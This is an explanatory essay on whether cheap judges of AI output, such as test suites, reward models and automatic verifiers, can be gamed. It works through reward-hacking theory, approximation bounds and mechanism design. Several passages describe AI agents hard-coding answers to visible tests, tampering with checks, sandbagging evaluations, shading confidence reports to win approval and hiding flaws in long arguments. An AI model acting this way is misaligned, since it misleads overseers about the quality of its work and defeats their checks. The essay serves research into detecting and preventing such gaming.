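# Can cheap approximate judges of AI systems be gamed?

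## What is a cheap judge, and what counts as gaming it?

A cheap judge is any method of scoring an AI system's output that takes much less time or money than the evaluation its users would carry out if they had unlimited amounts of both. Examples include a suite of automatic tests for a computer program, a small language model that grades essays, a reward model (a neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer), and a contractor who spends two minutes reviewing a legal memo. Developers rely on such judges during training, when the score determines which behaviour the learning algorithm reinforces, and later, when they decide whether finished work is good enough to use.

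Developers use cheap judges because AI systems produce more work than experts can review. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts, and a score strengthens whatever worked. Every attempt needs a score, and experts cannot read them all. The same problem arises with finished work. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecBench* that coding agents, AI systems that write and revise software on their own, produce more code than any developer can review, which leaves the test suite as the only check.

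Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the term. The first, from 2016, is about making effective use of limited human oversight when training an AI system. The second, from 2022, is about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. According to the paper, there is no known documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

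For AI systems of the near future, reviewers' limited time may matter more than their limited ability. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that a person with enough time could work out whether almost any single action of such a system was good, but that nobody has enough time to do this for every action. Suppose an agent adds a feature to a program. A reviewer could read the agent's whole record of work, learn the relevant parts of the code and decide whether the change opened a security hole. That might take a day, and the agent may submit fifty changes in a morning. So the developer limits how much review each action gets, and that limit determines how subtle a flaw the review will catch. Longer reviews also delay the agent, which sits idle while it waits for a verdict.

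In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team writes that a training signal should be cheap to produce in bulk, reflect what the user really wants, and remain reliable when the system being trained optimizes against it. The team describes unit tests, small automatic checks of single functions, as cheap and fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. Language models acting as judges are cheap and cover much more, but a system that keeps getting stronger can exploit them. Human experts can judge what the user wants and are hard to fool, but there are never enough of them. Calling unit tests fairly robust seems a little generous, because the paper also describes agents that tampered with the tests or looked up the finished solution.

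### The true standard, the judge and the gain from gaming

Let V(x) be the value of an output x under the *true standard*, the evaluation we would use if resources were unlimited, and let J(x) be the judge's score for x. *Gaming* means raising J without raising V. Machine-learning researchers mostly call this "reward hacking", and they call J a proxy for V.

To put a size on the problem, let x_V be the output with the highest V among all those the system could produce, and x_J the output with the highest J. The *gain from gaming* is

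G = V(x_V) − V(x_J),

the fall in V when a system maximises J instead of V. (The system gains the score; G measures what its overseer pays for it.) Where several outputs tie for the top score, x_J stands for the worst of them, because nothing in the score steers the system towards a better one. G is zero only if every output that tops the judge's ranking is also a best output under the true standard.

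*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter test. It calls a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank some two behaviors in opposite orders, however small the differences in reward. Its example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would rather have the two rooms clean. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable, because no change that raises the score makes the house worse. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, so G is still 1.

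G is hard to measure when nobody knows what the best possible output would be, which is often the case. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore compare against a baseline. They define reward hacking by two conditions. J must correlate with V on the behaviour of some existing "base policy", such as a model before it trains against the judge, and optimising J must leave V lower than it was under the base policy. The first condition rules out scores such as −V, which would also drive V down but which nobody would have taken for a reasonable judge. The second rules out results that are mediocre but no worse than the base policy's.

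V is an idealisation. *The Verification Horizon* observes that people often cannot state everything they want until a bad result shows them what they left out. In experiments, V is nearly always a second judge that costs more than the first.

### Twenty tests out of a thousand

Suppose a software fix should pass 1,000 tests. Running them all takes too long, so the judge runs 20. Let V be the share of the 1,000 tests that a fix passes, and J the share of the 20.

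In one version, the judge draws 20 tests at random for each submission and keeps them secret. A fix that fails 10% of the full set passes any one test with probability 0.9 and all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A fix that fails 1% of the full set passes all 20 about 82% of the time. The judge therefore makes many mistakes, but the system can't exploit them, because the expected value of J is exactly V for every possible fix. A system that maximises its expected score can raise it only by repairing more of the program, so G is zero.

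In the other version, the judge runs the same 20 tests every time, and the system has access to them. A fix can check for each of the 20 inputs, return a stored answer, and fail the other 980 tests. It is certain to pass, so J is 1, while V is 0.02. An honest repair scores no higher, so G is 0.98. Both judges run 20 tests and take the same compute, but a system can manipulate only this one.

Keeping the tests secret also helps less if the system can resubmit until it passes. If each try uses a fresh draw of tests, the fix that fails 10% of the tests has about a 73% chance of passing within ten tries. If every try uses the same draw and the system learns which tests it failed, those tests are no longer secret.

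Some experiments set up this arrangement deliberately. Zhao and colleagues give an agent a written specification and a visible set of tests, each covering one feature, and hold back a second set that combines the features as real use would. They measure gaming as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. *Countdown-Code* (2026) doesn't treat passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones as evidence of reward hacking by itself, because ordinary bad code does that too. Its monitor looks for signs of cheating, such as values copied from the visible tests into the program. An overseer deciding how far to trust a score needs the whole gap, because V is just as low whether the agent cheated or blundered, but someone repairing the training process needs to know which it was.

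### Three kinds of accuracy

The secret tests and the known tests can be equally accurate in one sense. If the 20 known tests were originally picked at random, both judges will be wrong about equally often on fixes by programmers who have never seen those tests. This is *average accuracy on ordinary outputs*, and it is the easiest kind to measure, because one can collect typical work, score it both ways and compare the results. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate a larger number of human drivers. Average speed is a sensible stand-in for short commutes there, because the two are correlated under typical human driving. Even this kind of accuracy can be hard to measure reliably. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of the programs that mark answers during training, found two configurations of one marking library that disagreed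 on 49.9% of the cases.

*Accuracy on every possible output* is a much stricter standard, which requires the judge to be within some ε of V for every x, including outputs that no one has produced. The known tests fail it badly, with an error of 0.98 on the fix that stores its answers. Laidlaw and colleagues find that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in certain situations, so this guarantee is often unavailable.

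Whether gaming a judge is worthwhile depends on the judge's *accuracy on the outputs an optimiser will find*. This is hard to measure because the judge helps determine which outputs those are. A developer who checks a judge on last month's outputs and then trains against it has measured its accuracy on the wrong sample.

The difference would matter less if errors fell at random. Suppose a judge is right about 99.9% of ordinary outputs. A system can't easily produce more of the errors if they are scattered without pattern, but if they all belong to one recognisable type, it can produce that type every time and the judge will be wrong about every output. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, makes this point about learning theory, which typically guarantees success in a fraction 1−ε of cases and treats the remaining ε as randomly distributed. For safety, the worst case is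 an advanced system that controls where the failures fall.

Real errors follow patterns. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examined faulty marking programs and found that each type of bug let through its own recognisable family of wrong answers, and that even a simple search could exploit these to get high scores for incorrect work. Human judges have patterned errors too. According to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, their biases are highly correlated over time and between judges, so adding more judges may just repeat the same mistake.

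### Words from computer science and economics

Much of the theory of cheap judges comes from computer science and from mechanism design, the branch of economics about designing rules for self-interested participants.

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. This is the usual formal meaning of "cheap". Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, but trying every subset of n objects takes 2ⁿ steps, which is more than a quintillion for sixty objects.

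An *approximation scheme* is a method that comes within any chosen error ε of the right value, but needs more computation as ε shrinks. The lecture notes *Approximation in Mechanism Design* give the example of an airline with a fixed number of seats and bids from parties of different sizes. Finding the most valuable set of parties that fits is an instance of the knapsack problem, which probably has no polynomial-time algorithm. But the lecture slides *Algorithmic Game Theory* describe a scheme that achieves at least 1−ε times the best total, in time polynomial in the number of parties and 1/ε.

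A rule is *monotone* if a better submission never receives a worse result. Under such a rule, a party never loses its seats by raising its bid. The standard approximation scheme for the knapsack problem lacks this property, so a party can bid more and drop out of the chosen set. Briest, Krysta and Vöcking (2011) note in *Approximation Techniques for Utilitarian Mechanism Design* that most known approximation techniques have the same defect. A method can therefore be arbitrarily accurate and still give a participant a worse result for a better submission.

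A *dominant strategy* is one that is best whatever the other players do. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding exactly what the object is worth to the bidder is dominant. A rule is *strategy-proof* if honesty is a dominant strategy for every participant, so nobody can gain by misreporting. The lecture notes *CSE 6319 Notes 3* (2022) discuss groups that must agree on one point along a line. For example, suppose three colleagues want an office thermostat set to 18, 20 and 23 degrees. If the rule takes the average, the colleague who wants 23 can raise the result from 20.3 to 22.7 by claiming to want 30. If the rule takes the middle value, the result stays at 20 however much she exaggerates.

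An *oracle* is a black box that answers single questions. Theorists use one to stand for human judgement. An algorithm can send it the question "is this summary fair?" and get back a yes or a no, with no account of how people decide. An oracle can also be a document. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), a checker queries a long proof by giving a position and getting back the bit at that position.

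### Three ways to game a judge

The most direct way is to exploit errors in the score by producing outputs for which J is too high, as with the stored answers to the 20 known tests. Zhao and colleagues tested agents on writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. One agent delivered 2,900 lines built around a table of memorised test inputs.

When a rule relies on what a system discloses about itself, such as its confidence or its abilities, the system can also game it by misreporting, even if the scoring contains no error. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown to the people who deploy them. In its model, an agent can conceal a capability but cannot fake one. A capable agent may therefore do badly on purpose in an evaluation, known as sandbagging,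 if the result determines what it may do afterwards. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) analyses a related difficulty with confidence reports, which arises when a report both earns a reward for accuracy and triggers a decision. Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.93 that its code is safe, and the overseer approves anything reported at 0.95 or above. Under a squared-error penalty, reporting 0.95 instead of 0.93 raises the agent's expected penalty by only 0.0004, which almost any interest in approval would outweigh.

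The remaining way to game a judge is to persuade it with arguments. A judge who cannot check a claim directly may ask for reasons, and the system chooses which reasons to give. It may appeal to a known human bias, or hide a flaw so deep in a long chain of steps that nobody can find it. UK AISI's alignment team calls this the problem of obfuscated arguments: in some protocols, a dishonest system can construct an argument in polynomial time that an honest one would need exponential time to refute. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and each looks for flaws in the other's arguments. This works only if finding flaws doesn't take vastly more computation than hiding them.

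## Can a judge that is only approximately right be safe to optimise against?

Yes, provided that its error is small on every output the system could produce. Suppose J(x) and V(x) never differ by more than ε, whatever x is. Let x_V again be the best output under the true standard and x_J the output with the highest score. Then:

1. V(x_J) ≥ J(x_J) − ε, because the judge overrates x_J by at most ε.
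2. J(x_J) ≥ J(x_V), because no output scores higher than x_J.
3. J(x_V) ≥ V(x_V) − ε, because the judge underrates x_V by at most ε.

Chaining the three gives V(x_J) ≥ V(x_V) − 2ε, so the gain from gaming, G, is at most 2ε. Suppose a marker scores essays out of 100 and is never off by more than 3 points. An essay worth 90 and an essay worth 84 could then both get 87. A student who cares only about the mark might hand in the worse one and lose 6 points of real quality, which is the largest loss this marker's errors can cause.

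The proof does not depend on how capable the system is or how much it knows about the judge. If the system's score is η below the top score, the loss is at most 2ε + η.

For some judges a ratio is more natural than a fixed margin. Suppose V is never negative and J(x) always lies between αV(x) and V(x), for some α between 0 and 1. Then

V(x_J) ≥ J(x_J) ≥ J(x_V) ≥ αV(x_V).

The first step holds because the judge never overrates anything, the second because x_J has the top score, and the third because x_V gets at least α of its true value. For example, an auditor who confirms at least 90% of the genuine savings in any budget, and never credits a false one, can pick the budget with the highest confirmed savings and get at least 90% of the best possible savings. If the auditor could also overrate, up to V(x)/α, the guarantee would drop to α². Under either bound, the judge may still score a slightly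 better output below a slightly worse one, so it isn't necessarily monotone. This matters when participants report private information.

The bounds apply to the score of a whole output, but small errors at each step of a long task can add up to a large one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) analyses this problem for agents that plan inside a world model, a learned simulator of how their surroundings respond. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are never off by more than δ. Over an effective horizon of h steps, the simulated value of a policy can differ from its true value by up to h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ). With δ at 1%, that is 1 point over 11 steps and about 50 points over 100 steps, or half the maximum possible reward. The paper proves that errors this large can occur.

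### When only the average error is small

Learned judges rarely come with an error bound that holds for every output. Tests on sample outputs measure only average error, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that reward functions learned from human data often fail on behaviour unlike their training data.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at hard problems and 200 are correct. The judge accepts all 200, along with 98 (1%) of the 9,800 wrong answers. It is right about 9,902 of the 10,000 answers, so it is 99% accurate. But 98 of the 298 answers it accepted, about a third, are wrong.

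Selecting on the score has concentrated the errors. A system that draws at random from the accepted answers produces each of them about 34 times as often as before (10,000/298), and the judge's error rate rises by the same factor, from just under 1% to 33%. In general, if optimisation makes no output more than k times as common as before, the average error grows by at most a factor of k. Training can push k much higher than simple selection does. If a model learned to produce only the 98 wrong answers, k would be about 102 and the judge would be wrong every time.

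The reward is the same for all 298 accepted answers, so training can move towards either group. The 2ε bound doesn't help, because J is 1 and V is 0 on each of the 98 wrong answers. ε must therefore be 1 to cover every output, and the bound then guarantees only that the loss is at most 2, on a scale where it can never exceed 1.

### Standards that no fast judge can approximate

For some standards, no polynomial-time judge has a useful uniform bound unless P = NP, however hard a developer tries to build one. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

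The owner of a power grid might score a plan for running it by its worst case. The outcome depends on many conditions that may or may not hold, such as "the northern line is down" or "the reserve plant is running". The plan has m weak points, and each one fails if at least one of three listed conditions holds. V is the share of weak points that survive the worst scenario.

To compute V, the judge has to find the scenario in which the most weak points fail. This is the MAX-3SAT problem, which takes a list of clauses, each joining three statements with "or", and asks for the true-or-false setting that makes the most clauses true. A clause about three different conditions is false in only one of their eight combinations, so a random setting makes 7/8 of the clauses true on average. *Approximation thresholds for combinatorial optimization problems* lists 7/8 as both the ratio a known algorithm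 achieves and the limit for any fast algorithm.

Johan Håstad proved this limit. *On Approximability of Satisfiable k-CSPs* (2024) recounts his result that, for any η above 0, it is NP-hard to find a setting that makes more than 7/8 + η of the clauses true, even when some setting is guaranteed to make them all true. *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* adds that any polynomial-time algorithm with a ratio better than 7/8 would imply P = NP. The lecture notes *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) explain that such results are usually proved by showing that it is NP-hard to distinguish inputs with a high optimum from inputs with a low one. An algorithm accurate enough to distinguish them would then solve an NP-hard problem.

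For the grid, the gap is between two kinds of plan. In the bad kind, a single scenario brings down every weak point, so V is 0. In the better kind, no scenario brings down more than slightly over 7/8 of them, so V is just under 1/8. A judge whose error was always below 1/16 could tell the two apart by whether its score was above or below the midpoint. So no polynomial-time judge has a uniform error below 1/16, unless P = NP.

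V always lies between 0 and 1/8 for these plans, so a judge that scores every plan 1/16 has an error of at most 1/16. That judge is useless, because its scores don't distinguish sound plans from disastrous ones. The ratio bound is even harder to meet, because with any α above 0, J would be 0 exactly when V is 0, so the judge would have solved the NP-hard problem.

These results concern the hardest plans, and ordinary ones may be much easier to score. A system could try to make a hard plan on purpose by choosing a disastrous scenario first and building the plan around it. Concluding that it can hide the scenario from every fast judge requires a further assumption, stronger than P ≠ NP. Checking a disastrous scenario is also much easier than finding one, because once someone names the scenario, the judge only has to count the failures.

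### Judges that never reverse a ranking

Perhaps it is enough for a judge never to prefer the worse of two behaviours, even if it isn't close to V. Skalse and colleagues would then call the judge and V an unhackable pair of reward functions. Their two main theorems concern *policies*, rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. A reward function is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value, and two reward functions are *equivalent* if they put all policies in the same order.

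Their first theorem is that, on any set of policies that contains an open set, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent. Roughly, a set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy you can get by slightly changing its action probabilities. On such a set, any judge that ranks some policies above others, but not exactly as V does, puts some pair in the wrong order.

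Rewarding the cleaning robot for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe in this sense if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. It stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, scores only 0.5 but is worth 1.5. The judge therefore ranks the first policy higher, although the owner prefers the second.

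A short argument proves the theorem for policies that can remember a coin toss. Suppose one policy is best under both J and V, another is worst under both, and J and V are rescaled so that these policies are worth 1 and 0. The system can choose between them by tossing a biased coin at the start, and the right bias achieves any value between 0 and 1, with the same value under J and V. Now suppose some other policy is worth 0.6 under V but 0.4 under J. Tossing a fair coin is worth 0.5 under both, so V ranks the policy above the coin toss and J ranks it below. J and V can avoid every such reversal only if they agree on every policy after rescaling.

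Policies without memory require a longer proof, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a new one that is easy to picture. At any policy, V and J each have a direction of steepest increase. Unless these directions coincide, some small change in the action probabilities raises J and lowers V. If they coincide throughout the open set, V and J rank policies identically everywhere.

Skalse and colleagues show that a good learning algorithm can't avoid the reversed pairs just by staying near the top of the score, because the policies within any fixed margin of the best score still contain an open set. The policies that are nearly deterministic also contain an open set.

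The second theorem is more encouraging. It applies to a finite set of policies, such as twenty finished versions of a model from which a developer picks one. Skalse and colleagues state that, for any such set, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with another that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes V into its opposite and stops when two policies first tie. Before that, no two policies have changed order.

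The 2026 paper found that this theorem needs one more condition. If each policy is represented as a point recording how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less, the points must not all lie on a single line. If they do, any reward function that doesn't tie all the policies either keeps V's order or completely reverses it, and the first tie is between all of them. Two points always lie on a line, so the original theorem fails for every set of two policies. The correction is small, as the paper says, and most sets of policies meet the condition.

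Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that some unhackable judge exists. Whether a particular judge is unhackable depends on how its scores compare with the true values. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that gets a reward of 1 for each of three rooms it cleans. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a higher reward always means more valuable cleaning. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the robot still gets more reward for cleaning the first two, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the third alone.

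Skalse and colleagues conclude from the negative theorem that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The second half of that conclusion goes further than the theorem. A judge within ε of V everywhere is usually hackable, since it reverses some close pairs, but optimising it loses at most 2ε of V. Under their definition, reversals of any size count, even those that training would never reach. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change and get a low score for it. They concede that the definition is "arguably too strict" and suggest counting only reversals above some size.

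The looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues avoids part of this problem, because it counts a policy as hacking only if it does worse than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition, so proving that the optimised policy does at least as well as the base policy is enough to rule out hacking.

### Telling correct answers from accepted errors

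Training on the 99% accurate judge can end well or badly, depending on which of the two accepted groups grows. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer. They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer, and they use "hack" to mean a wrong answer that the checker accepts.

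Let p be the probability that the checker accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The probability of a correct answer is then p(1−q). In their idealised model of training p never falls, but q may rise too. Correctness drops whenever

p × (rate of change of q) > (1−q) × (rate of change of p),

that is, when the shift towards hacks costs more than the extra acceptance brings in.

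Two forces act on q. The first, which Moya and colleagues call *hack bias*, arises because the hacks that the model already produces earn reward, so training reinforces them. This effect grows with their share. The second, *leakage*, depends on what distinguishes correct answers from rejected ones. If correct answers are tidier than rejected ones, and hacks are tidier still, then learning to be tidy also makes the model hack more. Leakage can also work in the opposite direction and reduce hacking.

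In the simplest case, with one answer of each kind and a separate adjustable weight for each, the more common accepted answer increases its lead. If optimising against the 99% accurate judge worked like this, correct answers would gain, since they start at 2% and the wrong answers it accepts start at just under 1%. But in a neural network, answers share parameters, so the more common group does not necessarily come out ahead.

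Moya and colleagues tested this in small simulated problems where they knew which answers were correct. The checker accepted two thirds of answers at the start. When 10% of those were hacks, correctness rose throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. With the starting share of hacks held at 30%, changing only the features of the rejected answers determined whether correctness fell at all.

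A developer can't tell whether the checker is accepting wrong answers from the training record alone, even if it includes every prompt, answer, verdict and parameter update. Consider two worlds where the checker gives the same verdicts, but everything it accepts is correct in the first and some of it is wrong in the second. Training uses only those verdicts to judge answers, so with the same random choices the two runs match step by step. Any monitor that uses only this record therefore raises false alarms in the first world exactly as often as it detects real hacks in the second.

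Knowing that hacks exist doesn't solve this. In a second pair of worlds, the correct answers in one are the hacks in the other, so any guess about whether an accepted answer is correct will be right in one world and wrong in the other. No automatic correction based on the record can therefore guarantee fewer hacks without fewer correct answers, because a correction that achieves this in one world reduces correct answers without reducing hacks in the other. This applies to the common practice of penalising a model for moving far from its starting point, which limits how much the hack rate can change but not whether it goes up or down.

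The argument is about guarantees that hold no matter which outputs are actually correct. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor that uses some knowledge of the task can do better. For example, a programmer who sees a table of stored test answers knows it isn't a real solution, but that knowledge comes from outside the checker's verdicts.

Their remedy is to get this knowledge from audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is really correct. The training procedure uses the audited hacks to estimate which change in the model's parameters would make hacks more likely. It removes the part of that change that would affect the acceptance rate, then moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The acceptance rate then grows as fast as it would without the correction, at least for small steps, and any probability that the correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers. The proof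 requires that the audits cover every hack the model might produce and that the correction be stronger than the effect of the reward. Auditing a random sample of answers can give the right correction on average, as long as every accepted answer could be selected, but a small sample can give a correction in the wrong direction.

For the main experiment they trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code. A correct answer has all twelve resulting digits right, but the checker looked only at the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack. The starting model had learned from a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. Each run then lasted 20 rounds and used 320 answers. The results on new prompts, averaged over five runs for each trained version, were:

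| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Checker's reward only | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Full correction, every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Full correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Simpler correction, every accepted answer audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Simpler correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

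The simpler correction skips the step that protects the acceptance rate. It ended up just as accurate, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the audits. The protection did make progress faster. After five rounds, the full correction had reached 85.0% correctness on a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6% for the simpler one.

The experiment's setup made it easier for the remedy to work in some ways. The researchers planted only one kind of hack and taught it to the model, which had already seen correct solutions. The audits also took no extra evaluation and were never wrong, because the task came with its answers. Elsewhere, an audit means running the expensive evaluation that the developer wanted to avoid, and even the runs of the full correction that used fewer audits needed about 72 for 320 answers.

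## What must a scoring rule satisfy for honest reporting to pay?

A judge can audit some work directly, but it often also depends on what participants say about themselves, such as how sure an agent is that its code is safe, or how much a team would gain from another hour of computing time. A judge that handles such reports almost perfectly can still reward participants for lying.

Algorithmic mechanism design studies this problem in cases where the best outcome is too hard to compute exactly. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) gives a small example of what can go wrong. Alice values an item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. In a second-price auction, bidding honestly is a dominant strategy, so Alice wins and pays $1.7 million. Suppose instead that the item goes to the second-highest bidder, who pays the third-highest bid. This works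 fairly well if everyone bids honestly, because Bob gets the item and values it at 85% of what Alice does. But Alice does better by bidding just below Bob, Bob then wants to bid below Alice, and Carol may end up with the item. No bidder has a dominant strategy, and the outcome depends on what the bidders guess about each other.

The sloppy procedure isn't monotone, since a winning bidder can lose by bidding more.

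### Monotone rules and the payments that go with them

Suppose each participant has one private number v, the value to it of each unit that the rule hands out. It reports a number b, receives x(b) units and pays p(b), so its benefit is v·x(b) − p(b). Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, state a lemma that Roger Myerson proved in 1981: payments that make a rule strategy-proof, so that no participant can gain by reporting dishonestly, exist if and only if the rule is monotone, meaning that x(b) never falls as b rises, whatever the others report.

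A short argument shows why monotonicity is necessary. Take two possible values, v and a higher one, w. If honesty is best for both, then

v·x(v) − p(v) ≥ v·x(w) − p(w)

w·x(w) − p(w) ≥ w·x(v) − p(v).

Adding the two lines cancels the payments and leaves (w − v)(x(w) − x(v)) ≥ 0, so x(w) can't be smaller than x(v) when w > v. If a rule violates this condition, no choice of payments will make honest reporting optimal.

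For a monotone rule, the lemma also gives the payments. If a participant who reports zero pays nothing, then

p(b) = ∫₀ᵇ s dx(s),

which charges for each extra unit at the lowest report that would have earned it. Suppose a rule grants one hour of computing time to anyone who reports at least 4 per hour, and a second hour to anyone who reports at least 7. A team that reports 10 gets two hours and pays 4 + 7 = 11. If an hour is really worth 10 to the team, its benefit is 20 − 11 = 9, but if it had reported 5 it would have got one hour for 4 and a benefit of only 6. A team with a true value of 6 gets a benefit of 2 by being honest and only 1 by claiming 10.

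When the rule only decides who wins, the winner pays its *critical value*, the lowest report that would still have won. Changing its report can affect whether it wins but not the price it pays, as in a second-price auction.

Monotonicity without payments can make matters worse. If a higher claim never hurts and costs nothing, everyone should claim as much as possible.

### A better item that loses its place

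The standard approximation scheme for the knapsack problem isn't monotone because of how it rounds the items' values. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan, 2014) describes the usual method for a closely related auction, which rounds every value down to a multiple of some scale and then solves the rounded problem exactly. Rounding leaves few possible totals, so the algorithm can quickly fill in a table of the least weight needed to reach each one.

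With n items, each step of the scale is ε times the largest value, divided by n. Each item loses less than one step, so any set loses at most ε times the largest value. The best set is worth at least as much as the most valuable item, so the method gets at least 1−ε times the best possible total.

Suppose five jobs compete for a machine with 10 free hours, and each job's owner reports its value. With ε = 0.5, the scale is a tenth of the largest value. The table shows what happens when the value of item 1 rises from 10 to 10.1:

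| Item | Weight | Value | Units at scale 1 (item 1 worth 10) | Units at scale 1.01 (item 1 worth 10.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10, then 10.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 8.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.9 | 7 | 7 |
| Items 1, 2 and 3 together | 10 | 16, then 16.1 | **16** | 14 |
| Items 4 and 5 together | 10 | 16.4 | 15 | **15** |

At first, items 1, 2 and 3 beat items 4 and 5 by 16 steps to 15. When item 1 becomes slightly more valuable, the step size increases for every item. Items 2 and 3 were worth exactly three steps each, so each now rounds down to two. Items 4 and 5 were worth more than a whole number of steps, so they lose none. They now win by 15 to 14, and the increase in item 1's value has caused it to lose its place.

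Inaccuracy isn't the cause, because the method reached about 98% of the best total in the first case and found the best set in the second. It was only guaranteed to reach at least half of the best total.

If item 1 is really worth 10.1, its owner can win by reporting 10. Let P be the extra amount the owner pays when winning with a report of 10 rather than losing with a report of 10.1. Honesty requires P to be at most 10 if the item is worth 10, but at least 10.1 if it is worth 10.1, so no price can prevent this. Item 1 loses with any report from just above 10 to about 10.6, but wins again above about 11.3. With a smaller ε, only sets with closer totals could swap places, but the scale would still depend on the largest report.

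### Scales that do not depend on the reports

Briest and colleagues repaired the scheme by removing this dependence. Their version runs the same procedure with a series of scales that do not depend on the item values and takes the best solution, according to the summary in Yu and Chau (2013), *Complex-Demand Knapsack Problems and Incentives in AC Power Systems*.

To see why this works, suppose first that there is a single scale of 1, fixed before anyone reports. Item 1 counts for 10 units whether it is worth 10 or 10.1, so its set wins 16 to 15 in both cases. When a winner raises its report, every set that contains it gains the same number of units, possibly zero, and every other set's total stays the same. The winning set therefore still wins, as long as the rule always breaks ties the same way.

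No single fixed scale suits all inputs. A scale of 1 rounds any value below 1 down to zero, and it makes the table enormous if the values run into billions. The algorithm can instead try many scales, each twice the one before, and compare the winning sets by their rounded totals, converted back into ordinary values. At any scale, raising a winner's report can't lower the total of its own set or raise the total of a set without it. The algorithm can also cap very large values at each scale to keep the tables small. This preserves monotonicity because a capped value never falls when the report rises. At least one scale will be fine enough to get within ε of the best total, so the method is monotone and can be made as accurate as needed.

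Briest and colleagues turned this into a general method for converting algorithms that are fast when the numbers are small into monotone approximation schemes. It works for problems such as the knapsack problem, finding short paths under a constraint, and scheduling jobs with deadlines. The method applies to *single-minded* participants, who each want one particular thing and gain nothing from getting less. They may lie about how much of a resource they need as well as about its value, so monotonicity requires that a winner still win if it reports a higher value or a smaller need. Yu and Chau add that the rule should give each winner exactly what it asked for. Otherwise someone who needs six hours might ask for five in the hope of getting a sixth.

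Even when every step of a procedure is monotone, the whole may not be. Chekuri and Gamzu (2009), in *Truthful Mechanisms via Greedy Iterative Packing*, prove this with an example that can be restated as filling two machines, each free for one day. The jobs are:

- two half-day jobs worth 11 each
- a three-quarter-day job worth 15
- a quarter-day job worth 5
- two full-day jobs worth 19 each.

The rule fills one machine at a time. For each machine, it makes one plan by taking the most valuable jobs first and another by taking the jobs with the highest value per hour first, then keeps the plan with the higher total value. This rule is monotone for a single machine. The two half-day jobs go on the first machine, because that plan totals 22 and the other totals 19. The three-quarter-day and quarter-day jobs go on the second, where the totals are 20 and 19.

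If the value of the quarter-day job rises from 5 to 6, it becomes the job with the highest value per hour. So the second plan for the first machine starts with it and adds one half-day job, for a total of 17. A full-day job worth 19 beats that plan. The same thing happens on the second machine, so the quarter-day job is left unscheduled despite its higher value.

Chekuri and Gamzu show that the combined procedure stays monotone if each step is monotone and also *loser-independent*, which means that when a losing participant improves its bid, it either becomes a winner or leaves the outcome unchanged. So when developers chain judges together, for example by having one judge fill some of the places and another choose from what is left, checking that each judge is monotone isn't enough.

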